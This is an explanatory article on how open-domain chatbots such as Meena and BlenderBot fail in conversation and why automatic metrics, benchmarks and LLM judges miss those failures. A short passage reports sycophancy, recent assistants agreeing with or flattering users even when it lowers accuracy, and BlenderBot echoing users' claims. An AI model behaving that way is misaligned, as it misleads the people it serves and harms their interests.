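# How open-domain chatbots fail in public use, and what benchmark scores miss

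## Open-domain chatbots and the ways they are scored

An open-domain chatbot is a computer program meant to converse on any subject rather than complete one fixed task. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are well-known examples. Developers test these programs before release and publish many of the scores. People then use them for their own purposes, a stage engineers call deployment. In public use, some chatbots that scored well have contradicted themselves, repeated themselves and lost track of the conversation. The gap between their scores and their performance is due partly to how the programs work and partly to what the tests measure.

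An older kind of conversational program handles a single job. Mazumder and Liu (2022), in *Lifelong and Continual Learning Dialogue Systems*, give the example of a user who asks for an Italian restaurant for dinner. One module classifies the subject as restaurants and the user's intent as a search, and fills two slots, cuisine (Italian) and time (dinner). A second module tracks the slots, a third picks the next move, such as asking about price, and a fourth puts the question into words. Roller, Boureau and colleagues (2020), in *Open-Domain Conversational Agents*, a position paper from Facebook's AI laboratory, observe that this design works commercially in narrow fields such as plane tickets, but every new subject needs more hand-built modules.

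Open-domain chatbots replace the modules with a single neural network that learns from a large body of text to produce the whole reply. Their wider range makes them harder to measure, because a chat about someone's weekend doesn't clearly succeed or fail the way a restaurant search does. Skantze and Doğruöz (2023) noted in *The Open-domain Paradox for Chatbots* that ChatGPT declined small talk and would not name a favourite sport, and they doubted that it was an open-domain chatbot. But its users bring it any subject they like, so it fits the broader definition.

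Much of the research predates ChatGPT. From about 2017 to 2022, the main systems were Google's Meena and LaMDA, Facebook's BlenderBot, and the "socialbots" that university teams built for Amazon's Alexa Prize competition. Facebook opened BlenderBot's third version to the public in 2022, and ChatGPT followed that November. Results from the systems before ChatGPT show which failures can occur and how researchers learned to measure them, but not how often current assistants fail.

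### How a chatbot produces a reply

Each of these systems is built on a language model, a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and computes P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), the probability of each possible next word given the n words so far. (The real units are tokens, which may be parts of words.) The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the phrase "So long and thanks for". Its example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If the program picks "all", it adds the word to the text and runs the network again, and "the" now gets 0.77. The chance of the pair "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The program repeats this, word by word, until the network produces a marker that ends the reply.

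The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, the network predicts each next word across billions of words of text, and developers adjust its internal numbers after wrong predictions. BlenderBot's developers pretrained it on social media posts, then trained it on a smaller set of conversations by crowdworkers, people whom researchers pay online to chat with a system or rate its replies. After pretraining, developers train current assistants on instructions paired with good responses, then on pairs of responses from which a person or another model has picked the better one, and finally on problems whose answers a program can check, such as math problems.

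The network supplies only probabilities. A separate procedure, called decoding, uses them to pick the actual words. A program that always picked the most likely word would continue the textbook phrase with "all" every time, while one that drew words at random in proportion to their probabilities would write "the" a third of the time. With random drawing, the same question can get different answers. A developer can also change a chatbot's replies considerably by changing only the decoding procedure.

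Software turns a language model into a conversation partner by running it in a loop. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes how the software alternates the user's text with the model's and places a hidden prompt at the top, describing the character whose lines the model is to continue. Each new message is added to the text that the network takes as input. The network's weights stay fixed during a chat, so this growing text carries information from one reply to the next.

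Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions to show how a chatbot can answer questions about something it hasn't decided. A person picks an object at the start, but a chatbot with nowhere to record one has picked nothing, and each yes or no only has to fit its earlier answers. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits all the answers equally well. A chatbot's home town or job can work the same way, because until the text contains an answer, there is no fact for later answers to match. Many current models write out reasoning before they reply, which gives them a place to record such choices, but this helps only if the software keeps the reasoning for the next turn.

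The amount of text the network can take in also matters. In 2020 Roller and colleagues complained of a "goldfish memory", because developers typically cut the conversation down to its last few turns. A chatbot of that period might contradict an earlier statement because the statement was no longer in its input. Large models now accept hundreds of thousands of tokens, so this explanation is much less likely for an ordinary chat with a current assistant. If such an assistant contradicts itself, the cause is more likely to be how the network uses text it still has.

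### The model and the product

Members of the public usually reach a model through a product. The company adds a system prompt (hidden instructions placed before the user's messages) and often a memory, which inserts notes from earlier conversations into the model's input. The product may also search the web and insert the results. Filters block certain messages or replies, and serving software runs the system on the company's machines. Most benchmark scores come from the API, which lets programmers' own software send text directly to the model.

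A model can be set up differently on its public chat website than in the API, even under the same name. According to Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts*, Claude's web and mobile apps put a system prompt at the start of every conversation, and updates to that prompt do not apply to the API. For current models, Anthropic publishes one version of the prompt, which is used in some chats with web search turned off. It does not publish the versions used with web search on, so an outside tester cannot recreate the product exactly. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compared identical prompts sent through the API and the chat website, and found that the website scored systematically lower. A published score that is fair to the model may therefore overstate how well the public product performs.

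### Kinds of failure

*Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) defines 16 yes-or-no labels that a reader can apply to each reply in a transcript. Most definitions in the table follow the paper's, but drift of character is an addition. The exchanges are invented.

| Failure | Definition | Invented exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Self-contradiction | A statement conflicts with something the chatbot said earlier, often about itself. | The user asks about pets and gets "I have two dogs." Ten messages later the user asks the dogs' names and gets "I've never had a pet." |
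| Repetition | The chatbot says or asks again what the conversation has already covered. It may do so within one reply, within a conversation or across many conversations. | The chatbot asks what the user does for a living. The user answers "I'm a nurse" and gets "Lovely! And what do you do for a living?" |
| Incoherence | The reply makes no sense or does not fit the conversation. | The user asks "Is it cold there?" and gets "It is cold because the Tuesday of it is warm." |
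| Ignoring the user | A form of incoherence in which a fluent reply takes no account of the last message. | The user writes "My flight is cancelled and I'm stuck here" and gets "I like films. Do you like films?" |
| Invented facts | The reply presents false information as true. Researchers call this hallucination, especially where the person or thing does not exist. | The user asks which bridge links Ireland to Iceland and gets "The Atlantic Friendship Bridge, which opened in 1987." |
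| Drift of character | The persona, the set of facts and traits that the chatbot presents as its own, changes in the course of a conversation. | A cooking assistant opens with "Happy to help with dinner." After an hour of spy stories the user asks about rice and gets "Not on an open line, agent." |

Some of these failures take more conversation to detect than others. A single reply can contain an invented fact. Self-contradiction takes at least two statements, and drift of character may take dozens, even if none is wrong by itself. Shanahan and colleagues attribute this drift to the growing conversation, which extends or overwrites the hidden prompt's short description of the character and so changes the role, whether or not the user meant it to. Only someone who compares many chats or comes back every day will notice repetition across conversations.

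Work on recent assistants adds sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users even when this makes answers less accurate or harms the users' interests. It is harder to spot than the other failures because users, who are best placed to report it, may like it.

### From automatic scores to public use

The survey *Evaluating LLM-based Agents for Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) groups the ways of scoring a chatbot by who or what does the scoring: people, formulas, a mix of the two, or language models. For thinking about public use, it is more helpful to order the tests from the cheapest to the most realistic.

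The most basic scores are automatic metrics, which a program computes without a person judging the reply. Some count the words that a reply shares with one that a person wrote. Roller and colleagues illustrate the weakness of this method with the question "What are you doing tonight?", which has many good answers that share almost no words. Another metric, perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts the next word of real text (lower is better), so it doesn't test the chatbot's own replies.

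A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring rule, which developers use to compare systems. One of the best known, MMLU, has 15,908 questions in 57 areas, from medicine to law. Many benchmarks are on the web, where models get their training text, and Jurafsky and Martin warn that a score overstates a model's performance if the questions were in its training data. MT-Bench and its variants test conversation over several turns, but their designers wrote the user's messages in advance, so the messages don't change when the model gives a bad answer. *SimulatorArena* (2025) argues that prewritten messages make the conversations unnatural and shallow.

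Conversations have no answer key, and human judges are slow and expensive, so developers now often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's replies. They commonly check a small sample of its grades against those of experts. A language model can also play the user, so that the test needs no people at all. Roller and colleagues tried a version in which a chatbot talks to itself and people compare the transcripts. The results closely matched those from conversations with humans for most systems, but not all.

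Crowdworkers can also score chatbots by reading transcripts. In the simplest version, a worker sees one conversation and two candidate replies, and picks the better reply. This test doesn't detect a chatbot that repeats itself from turn to turn, because the worker sees only one of its replies. The chatbot also never has to build on its own earlier output. Comparing entire conversations side by side removes both problems, but researchers have to collect the conversations first.

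In a more expensive test, crowdworkers chat with the chatbot themselves for several minutes and then rate the conversation, usually from 1 to 5. They have no particular reason to talk to it, however, and Skantze and Doğruöz argue that this narrows the conversation. In an earlier study, the two researchers sorted a sample of Meena's published test chats by type and found that almost all were small talk. The same was true of the comparison chats between Google employees, whom the testers had paired at random and asked to talk about anything. This suggests that the open-ended instructions, rather than the chatbot, caused the small talk.

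Public use is the most realistic setting for evaluating a chatbot, since users arrive with their own aims and may stay for months. Few of them want to fill in a questionnaire after each chat, so developers often count behaviour instead, such as the number of turns before a user gives up. These counts can still be poor measurements. Roller and colleagues caution that a chatbot that keeps asking for clarification will lengthen its conversations while frustrating users.

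The ladder is a simplification, because it mixes the source of the user's messages with the choice of judge. A test in which an LLM judge grades chats from real users belongs near the top by source but near the bottom by judge. The ladder is still useful for stating the central question, which is what a system's good results on the lower rungs imply about how it would do on the top one. The answer probably depends on the type of failure. A benchmark of single questions is relevant to invented facts, but much less so to repetition over a long chat.

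A pilot study by Finch and colleagues shows that a chatbot can lead on one test and do badly on a closely related one. They picked six chatbots, each with leading results on some research task, and had ten students hold 30-turn conversations with them. Four of the chatbots earned average ratings between 3.3 and 4.1 out of 5. The other two, DukeNet and CEM, averaged 1.9 and 1.1, although both could write reasonable single replies, and the team dropped them from the main study. The pilot collected only 9 conversations with DukeNet and 12 with CEM, so the exact averages are unreliable, but differences that large are hard to explain by chance.

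Scores can also improve when testing moves from fixed prompts to ordinary use. The US standards agency NIST (2025) tested several applications with fixed prompts and again in field tests, in which people used them for assigned but ordinary tasks such as planning a meal. On NIST's risk scale, where 10 is worst, a travel planner scored 0.72 with the fixed prompts and 2.36 in the field, and a television guide scored 2.29 and then 4.29. A meal planner, however, improved from 6.30 to 2.80. Its fixed prompts included a request for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better", so they may have been harder to handle than the requests people came up with themselves.

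## How well automatic scores match human judgement

A developer can compute an automatic score for every new version of a chatbot in minutes and at little cost. The score is useful only if it is higher for replies people like than for replies they don't. Researchers check this by having people rate a set of replies and correlating the ratings with the automatic scores. A correlation of 1 means the scores and ratings rank the replies in the same order, while a correlation near 0 means the scores carry almost no information about the ratings.

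### Counting shared words

The best-known word-overlap score is BLEU, which researchers built to grade machine translation. It compares a chatbot's reply with a reference, meaning a reply that a person gave at the same point in the conversation. P₁ is the share of the reply's words that also appear in the reference, and P₂ is the same share for pairs of adjacent words. The two-word version of the score is

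BLEU-2 = b × √(P₁ × P₂)

where b is a penalty that drops below 1 if the reply is shorter than the reference. Longer versions add runs of three and four words.

Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, give an example in which someone suggests going to see a movie. The reference is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." A chatbot replies, "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" Both are good answers, but they have no words in common, so P₁ is 0/9 and the BLEU score is zero. A made-up nonsense reply, "I hate that stuff, let's do the active film," gets a BLEU-2 score of about 0.70. Seven of its nine words and five of its eight word pairs appear in the reference, and it is the same length, so b is 1 and the score is √(7/9 × 5/8). The problem is less serious in translation, where the original sentence limits what a good answer can contain.

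To see how often this matters, Liu and colleagues took 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from a collection of technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. Each conversation had five candidate replies: one written by a person, one drawn at random from the rest of the data, and three from chatbot models of the time. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated the replies from 1 to 5, and the team dropped two volunteers whose ratings agreed poorly with the rest.

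On the Twitter data, BLEU-2 had the highest rank correlation with the human ratings, at 0.36. Two other overlap scores, METEOR and ROUGE, reached 0.19 and 0.12. Three scores that compare word meanings by representing each word as a list of numbers had correlations between 0.21 and 0.23. On the Ubuntu data, no score had a statistically significant correlation with the ratings, and a few correlations were slightly negative. The human raters agreed with one another far more closely. When the team split them at random into two halves, the halves' ratings correlated at about 0.95.

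Even the 0.36 figure partly reflects features that have little to do with quality. It fell to 0.20 when the team removed punctuation and very common words. BLEU scores were also lower when the reply and the reference differed in length by six words or more, but human ratings hardly changed.

The study is small, with 100 replies from each source and one reference for each conversation. It also correlates scores with human ratings one reply at a time, whereas BLEU was designed to be averaged over a large test set, preferably with several references. Averaging would remove some of the noise. But on large test sets, the meaning-based scores showed clearly significant differences between several of the chatbot models, and these scores still barely correlated with the ratings. Two chatbots' scores may therefore differ reliably even when users would notice no difference between the chatbots.

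Word-overlap scores do little better with recent models. For *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) hired professional writers to compose hundreds of conversations, and had models including GPT-5 and DeepSeek v3 write alternative next turns. Variants of ROUGE correlated at 0.24 to 0.34 with human ratings of how closely the content matched the writer's own turn. That comparison should have suited a word-overlap score.

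### Perplexity and Google's case for it

To compute perplexity, a program gives the network a real conversation and records the probability it assigned to each word that a person actually wrote next. For m words with probabilities p₁ to pₘ,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(−1/m) = exp(−(1/m) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Suppose the real reply is "I love dogs" and the network gives the three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. The perplexity would be the same if the network had treated each word as a choice among four equally likely words. If it had given "dogs" a probability of only 1/1000, the perplexity would have been 20. The lowest possible value is 1, which requires a probability of 1 for every word. Perplexities can be compared only between networks tested on the same text, divided into the same units.

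Liu and colleagues left perplexity out of their study, partly because it does not grade individual replies. Four years later, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues at Google argued in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020) that perplexity was a good guide to quality. They presented Meena, a network with 2.6 billion parameters trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. To compare perplexity with human judgement, they introduced the Sensibleness and Specificity Average (SSA), a score based on human ratings.

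Crowdworkers produce the Sensibleness and Specificity Average (SSA) by answering up to two questions about each reply. They first decide whether the reply makes sense in context. It fails if anything seems confusing, illogical, out of place or factually wrong, or if it contradicts an earlier statement. If the reply makes sense, they then decide whether it is specific. "That's nice" is not a specific answer to "I love tennis", because it would fit dozens of other remarks, but a reply about Roger Federer is. SSA is the average of the percentage of sensible replies and the percentage of specific ones.

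The second question, whether a reply is specific, is there because dull chatbots do well on the first, whether it is sensible. The team built a program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Crowdworkers judged 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. But they judged none of its replies specific, so its SSA, the average of the two percentages, was 35%, compared with 51% for DialoGPT.

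Adiwardana and colleagues collected SSA in two ways. In the static test, each chatbot replied to 1,477 fixed openings of one to three turns, and five crowdworkers labelled each reply. In the interactive test, crowdworkers chatted with the chatbot about anything they liked for 14 to 28 turns and labelled its replies as they went. Each version of a chatbot had 100 of these conversations. Workers in the static test agreed only moderately, on sensibleness 76% of the time and on specificity 66%. Average scores were steadier, varying by only about one percentage point across repeated interactive tests of the same network.

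The team trained many versions of Meena, varying the number of layers, the design and the length of training. Perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in interactive SSA across these versions (R² = 0.93), and for 94% in the static test. The version with the lowest perplexity, 10.2, had an interactive SSA of 72%. With improved decoding and filters, the full system reached 79%. Two older chatbots, Mitsuku and Cleverbot, each scored 56%. People talking to each other scored 86%, the average of 97% for sensible messages and 75% for specific ones. The team concluded that a chatbot might reach the human score if developers could lower perplexity further, but said it was unclear whether the trend would continue.

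The human score comes from a somewhat different procedure, in which Google employees held conversations knowing that they were talking to a person, and five independent crowdworkers voted on each message. The seven-point gap between Meena and people is therefore less precise than it looks. The researchers also acknowledged that their conversations may have been too short to test long-term memory or deeper subjects, and that greetings and goodbyes may have counted for too much.

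### What a correlation across versions can show

Every point in Google's correlation is a version of the same system, with the same training data and decoding procedure. Among such versions, a network that has learned the data better will usually predict human replies better and write better replies itself. Perplexity is therefore a sensible way to choose between training runs, which is how the team used it. But the correlation is not evidence that perplexity could rank Meena against a chatbot of a different design. The paper reports SSA for the rival chatbots but not perplexity.

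Meena's improvement from 72% to 79% also shows how much perplexity can miss. The base and full systems use the same trained network, so their perplexity is identical, yet the full system closed half of the gap to the human score. Different settings for random word sampling added two points, and the other five came mainly from a rule that deleted candidate replies sharing long stretches of text with earlier turns. Another decoding change, generating 20 candidates and keeping the most probable one instead of generating a single reply, raised SSA by about ten points in the static test.

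The repetition rule dealt with a failure that users would have noticed. According to *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, about a third of the base model's conversations contained repetition across turns, typically towards the end. In one, Meena said four times in a row that it would love to go to Japan, while the user protested. The perplexity calculation could not have revealed this, because it gives the network only earlier messages written by real people. In public use, the network has to continue a conversation that contains its own mistakes.

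Google's result and the 2016 study are compatible because they concern different scores and different uses. Liu and colleagues found that word-overlap and meaning-based scores mostly can't tell a good reply from a bad one. Adiwardana and colleagues found that perplexity tracks average quality while developers improve one system. Neither study tested perplexity on chatbots of different designs, which is the comparison that someone choosing between products would need.

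### A contest with two rankings

A 2018 contest had already included a small comparison of that kind. *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues, 2019) describes how 23 teams entered chatbots that had to get to know a stranger while playing an assigned persona, such as an artist with four children and a new cat.

The organisers first ranked the entries on three automatic metrics: perplexity, Hits@1 and F1. Hits@1 was the percentage of cases in which the system picked the real next message from a list of 20. F1 measured word overlap by combining the share of the reply's words that were in the reference with the share of the reference's words that were in the reply. The top seven teams qualified for human evaluation, and six took part. Crowdworkers then had 100 short conversations with each chatbot and rated their enjoyment on a scale from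 1 to 4.

| Team | Automatic rank (of 23) | Perplexity (lower is better) | Hits@1 (%) | F1 (%) | Enjoyment (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost in Conversation | 6 | – | 17.1 | 17.77 | 3.11 |
| Hugging Face | 1 | 16.28 | 80.7 | 19.5 | 2.68 |
| Little Baby | 7 | – | 64.8 | – | 2.44 |
| Mohd Shadab Alam | 5 | 29.94 | 13.8 | 16.91 | 2.33 |
| Happy Minions | 3 | 29.01 | – | 16.01 | 1.92 |
| ADAPT Centre | 2 | 31.4 | – | 18.39 | 1.60 |

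Hugging Face led on all three metrics but lost the human evaluation to the team ranked sixth on them, and the team ranked second on the metrics came last with people. Across these six systems, the rank correlation between metric scores and human ratings is about −0.3, but six is too few to conclude that people tend to prefer systems with lower scores. All six had also passed the same filter, and the metrics would probably have matched human judgement better if the weakest entries had been included. The contest does show that metrics can fail to rank good systems correctly, even if they can screen out poor ones. Nobody rated the other 16 entries, so the filter may have removed a chatbot that people would have liked.

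Dinan and colleagues investigated why Hugging Face had lost. Two annotators who did not know which system they were reading also preferred Lost in Conversation, and a common complaint was that the Hugging Face chatbot asked too many questions. It started a reply with a question word 107 times in its 100 conversations, compared with 12 times for people. Each question may have been a reasonable next message, so metrics that grade one message at a time would not penalise it. The organisers called this explanation tentative. They also noticed that even the best systems contradicted themselves. For example, one chatbot said it was a snowboard instructor and later said it worked for a food company.

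The F1 metric had a more basic fault. The organisers strung together common words to make the sentence "i am you to do and your is like", and found that a program that always gave this reply would have scored 19.6, just ahead of every real entry.

The winning chatbot often repeated replies, but the human test was unlikely to detect this because its conversations lasted only four to six turns. Across the logs, only 86% of the chatbot's replies were unique, compared with 97% for Hugging Face and 99% for people. The organisers pointed out that users of a released system might tire of the repetition.

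A third evaluation came closer to public use. Unpaid volunteers, who had little reason to follow the instructions, chatted with the systems through Facebook Messenger and Telegram. Many of their conversations were senseless, offensive or off the task. One person typed little except "Bye" over and over, and the conversation still received 5 out of 5. The organisers had no systematic way to separate such conversations from the useful ones, so they discarded all the volunteers' results and decided the contest on the paid workers' ratings. This was a reasonable way to choose a winner, but it excluded the people who behaved most like the public, and they had tended to give lower ratings than the paid workers.

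### Language models as judges

LLM judges avoid some of these faults. An LLM judge takes the conversation and a set of instructions as input and outputs a score, a yes or no, or a choice between two conversations. It does not need a reference reply, and it can use everything the chatbot has said so far.

Researchers usually report how often a judge and a person give the same grade. This figure can mislead if nearly all the grades are the same, so many of them also report Cohen's kappa:

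κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce. It can be low even when two sets of scores usually match. *ES-MemEval* (2026) tests emotional-support chatbots. Its automatic judge and human raters gave the same score to 87% of one system's dialogues, but kappa was only 0.19 because the raters had given nearly everything a high mark. For another system, they agreed only 70% of the time, but kappa was 0.57.

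Automatic judges match people best in tests with narrow questions. In *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a benchmark of spoken conversations, people and judges applied written criteria to the same replies, producing 1,712 grades. Agreement with people, measured by kappa, was 0.87 for the best of six judges and 0.77 for the worst. *NC-Bench* (2026) found 95% agreement on whether a reply passed or failed, though with only 60 replies and one human annotator. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that a judge and one of the paper's authors agreed on 74 of 80 comparisons of quality in longer conversations.

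*MultiChallenge* (2025), a benchmark of difficult multi-turn conversations, shows how much the question given to an automatic judge matters. For each test item, a person wrote a yes-or-no question about the reply for the judge to answer. Judges matched experienced human raters 93% of the time with these questions, but 36% of the time when they had only the conversation and a general instruction to evaluate the reply. Writing such a question requires knowing in advance what the chatbot might get wrong, which is possible for a fixed benchmark but much harder for conversations that real users start.

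LLM judges do less well on broad questions of quality. Subasic and colleagues found correlations of 0.23 to 0.40 between LLM judges and human ratings of content. A simple numerical comparison with the writer's own turn reached 0.58, although ratings of similarity to that turn favour such a method. Some of the mismatch arises because human raters disagree with each other, which limits how consistently any judge can match them. A yes-or-no judge matched the human verdict 93% of the time where all five raters agreed, but about 76% of the time where only two raters gave the most common answer. All five agreed on only about a quarter of the items. An influential 2023 study of LLM judges, which *MindTailor* (2026) uses as its yardstick, found that people comparing two replies agreed with each other about 63% of the time, or 81% excluding ties.

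Using several judges does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), three judges agreed closely with one another (kappa 0.84) and ranked the tested models in almost the same order. That makes the ranking repeatable, but the judges could share a bias. The *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (2025) reports something similar from a contest for automatic conversation metrics, where every metric favoured a Mistral model that people had ranked significantly lower.

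### Whether judges notice contradictions

In *MEDAL* (Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso, 2025), LLM judges were worse than trained annotators at detecting incoherence, which included self-contradiction, even though all the evidence of a self-contradiction is in the transcript. The study had language models play both user and chatbot, and annotators marked eight kinds of fault in 600 selected dialogues in six languages. The annotators significantly outperformed the best judge on every fault except unintelligible text. Judges such as GPT-5 and o3 came close to the annotators on repetition and false information, but did badly on lack of empathy and poor common sense, with F1 scores below 0.4 (F1 combines the share of a judge's flags that were right with the share of real faults that it flagged). These results may overstate the judges' accuracy, because the team chose many of the dialogues from those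 in which another language model, GPT-4.1, had already detected a fault.

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RankJudge*, isolated contradictions more carefully. A language model wrote pairs of conversations about the same document, with one flaw in a single turn of one conversation. In the self-contradiction pairs, the flaw was subtle, so the chatbot might call something the primary factor and later call it one of several. To get credit, a judge had to pick the better conversation, find the flawed turn and name the type of flaw.

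On 94 of the 96 self-contradiction pairs that passed the automatic quality checks, at least one of the 21 judges was fully right and at least one was wrong. The judges were unanimous much more often on fabricated answers, in 52 of 156 pairs. Whether a test detects a subtle contradiction therefore depends heavily on which judge it uses. Weaker judges often labelled contradictions as evasion, so they may have noticed some of the problems but misnamed them. Under the paper's rating model, the odds of a fully correct answer on any given pair are nearly a thousand times higher for the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, than for the worst, gpt-oss-20b.

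Claude Opus 4.7 was a worse judge than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and rewriting its instructions did not close the gap. Rankings also depended on which model had written the conversations. GPT-5.5 ranked second when it had written them, but seventh when Opus 4.7 had. Tang and colleagues used factual conversations about research papers and company reports, so their results may not apply to a chatbot that contradicts itself about its home town.

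*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used an older open model, Llama 3.3 70B, to judge whether a model keeps or drops a claim when the user challenges it in a four-turn conversation. With four labels to choose from, the judge agreed with a human annotator about as well as two annotators agreed with each other (kappa 0.52 and 0.54 respectively). But where both annotators agreed, its label matched theirs only 45% of the time. This rose to 85% when the labels were reduced to kept or dropped.

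Even much more accurate judges would raise many false alarms when developers use them to search for rare failures in real conversations. Suppose that 20 in every 1,000 conversations contain a contradiction, and that a judge is right 93% of the time on both good and bad ones. It would find about 19 of the 20, but it would also flag about 69 of the 980 conversations that have none. Nearly four out of five flags would be false alarms, and a developer who counted every flag as a failure would overestimate the failure rate by a factor of more than four.

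## Tests in which people judge the conversation

People can read a whole conversation and say which chatbot they would rather talk to, so developers usually check automatic scores against these judgements. But the judgements depend on what the chatbot and its partner talked about, how long they talked and how much of the conversation the judge saw.

### Comparing two transcripts

People who choose between two single replies cannot see whether a chatbot repeats itself over a conversation. Ratings given after a chat are hard to compare across studies, because some workers rate more harshly than others and the first chatbot a worker talks to affects how they rate later ones.

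Li, Weston and Roller (2019) proposed ACUTE-EVAL, a test that avoids both problems. Researchers collect conversations between people and each of two chatbots. They then show another worker one conversation from each chatbot, side by side, with the human partners' lines in grey. The worker has to pick one chatbot in answer to a question such as "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" After many choices on different pairs, the researchers use a binomial test to check whether the winner's share differs from 50% by more than chance would explain. Each worker judges only a few pairs, and the researchers discard the answers of anyone who prefers a weak chatbot to a human in a trial comparison.

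The team chose its questions by trying 13 wordings on conversations in which a person was clearly better than a repetitive chatbot. When workers had to say which speaker was interesting and which was boring, 87% gave the same answer. When they had to say which was "more boring to talk to", only 70% agreed. Each wording had only about 20 answers, all on a single pair of conversations, so much of this gap may be due to chance.

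Li and colleagues also had workers compare self-chats, in which each chatbot talks to itself. The ranking was the same as when the chatbots talked to people, with one exception. The Hugging Face system, which had led the automatic metrics in the 2018 contest, ranked above three of the six other chatbots in conversations with people but lost to all six in self-chats, where it quickly broke down.

### BlenderBot's results and its known faults

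Facebook's researchers tested the first BlenderBot with ACUTE-Eval in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (Roller, Dinan and colleagues, 2020). Crowdworkers held 100 conversations with each version, starting with "Hi!" and lasting at least 14 turns. Other workers compared these with Google's published Meena conversations. They preferred the BlenderBot version with 2.7 billion parameters to Meena in 75% of comparisons and found it more human in 65%. They preferred BlenderBot to Google's recorded chats between people in 49% of comparisons, a statistical tie.

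The tie doesn't establish that BlenderBot converses at a human level, because the result depends on which people it is compared with. The people in Google's chats were colleagues, who may have known each other. BlenderBot won 56% of comparisons with chats between crowdworkers who were strangers, but the lead was not statistically significant. The Google employees' chats also beat the crowdworkers' chats by 56% to 44%.

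The result also depends heavily on the length of BlenderBot's replies. The developers set the decoding procedure to produce at least 20 tokens per reply. Without that minimum, the same network won only 21% of comparisons with the human chats and tied with Meena.

Roller and colleagues did not believe they were as close to solving open-domain conversation as the 49% implied, and they published a list of BlenderBot's failures. It occasionally contradicted itself, and it could ask what pets a user had after the user had mentioned a dog. It invented facts about real people and tended to claim whatever the user claimed, such as owning a dog and loving to walk it. It also relied on stock phrases. In its 100 conversations it used "Do you have" 110 times, compared with 6 times in the same number of human messages, and "have any hobbies" 34 times, compared with none.

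The researchers thought the test had missed the stock phrases because the conversations were short and workers judged each one separately. Factual errors were also rare in the test, probably because chats that open with "Hi!" seldom go deep enough into a subject to expose them.

An attempted repair supports this explanation. The team retrained the network with a penalty on phrases it used more often than people do, and its uses of "Do you have" fell from 110 to 60. Judges then preferred the chatbot to Meena in 64% of comparisons, down from 75%, but found it more human than Meena in 70%, up from 65%. In a direct comparison of the two versions' self-chats, the retrained one was slightly ahead, at 54%, which could be chance. The repair may therefore have done no harm, but a developer who looked only at the preference results against Meena would have kept the more repetitive version.

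The evidence that short conversations were to blame is weaker. Roller and colleagues collected another 100 conversations, each 28 turns long, and had workers judge the second halves. The results were not significantly worse than for the shorter conversations. The team concluded that the conversations needed to be longer still, or that judges had to see each one in full, which would be a lot of reading for someone who had not taken part.

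### Tests made of small talk

In *How "open" are the conversations with open-domain chatbots?*, Doğruöz and Skantze (2022) found that Google's test chats were nearly all small talk. Two annotators independently classified 50 of Meena's chats and 50 of the chats between people, using a list of 39 kinds of everyday conversation, such as gossip, making plans and breaking bad news. Two communication researchers had drawn up the list in the 1990s from students' diaries. Both annotators labelled 44 of the Meena chats and 49 of the human ones as mainly small talk.

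Small talk is an easy test for a chatbot that can't keep track of the conversation, because people accept sudden changes of subject and politely overlook odd remarks. A chatbot could do well at small talk and still be unable to help plan a trip.

To try something harder, the two researchers ran a pilot with 16 kinds of conversation. One tester held two conversations of each kind, one with BlenderBot and one with a human stranger who did not know the kind in advance. The tester had instructions to stick to the conversation's purpose even if the replies made no sense. Five judges, who believed that both transcripts came from chatbots, then compared each pair on a scale from −3 (definitely BlenderBot) to 3 (definitely the human). The table gives their average scores.

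| Kind of conversation | More coherent | More human | Preferred for a long conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking bad news | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Recent events | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Conflict | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Recapping the day | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Relationship talk | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Giving instructions | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Joking around | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Asking a favour | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
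| Making plans | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Making up after a quarrel | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Small talk | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Talking about problems | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Complaining | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Making a decision | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Gossip | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Persuading | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

BlenderBot did not come out ahead in any row, and the transcripts show why. In one, the tester offered to teach it a lentil soup recipe. BlenderBot said it would love to learn and asked several times for the tester's favourite recipe, but finally said it did not want one. In another, it agreed to do the tester's grocery shopping as a favour, then offered to take the tester to the shop to pick out the food.

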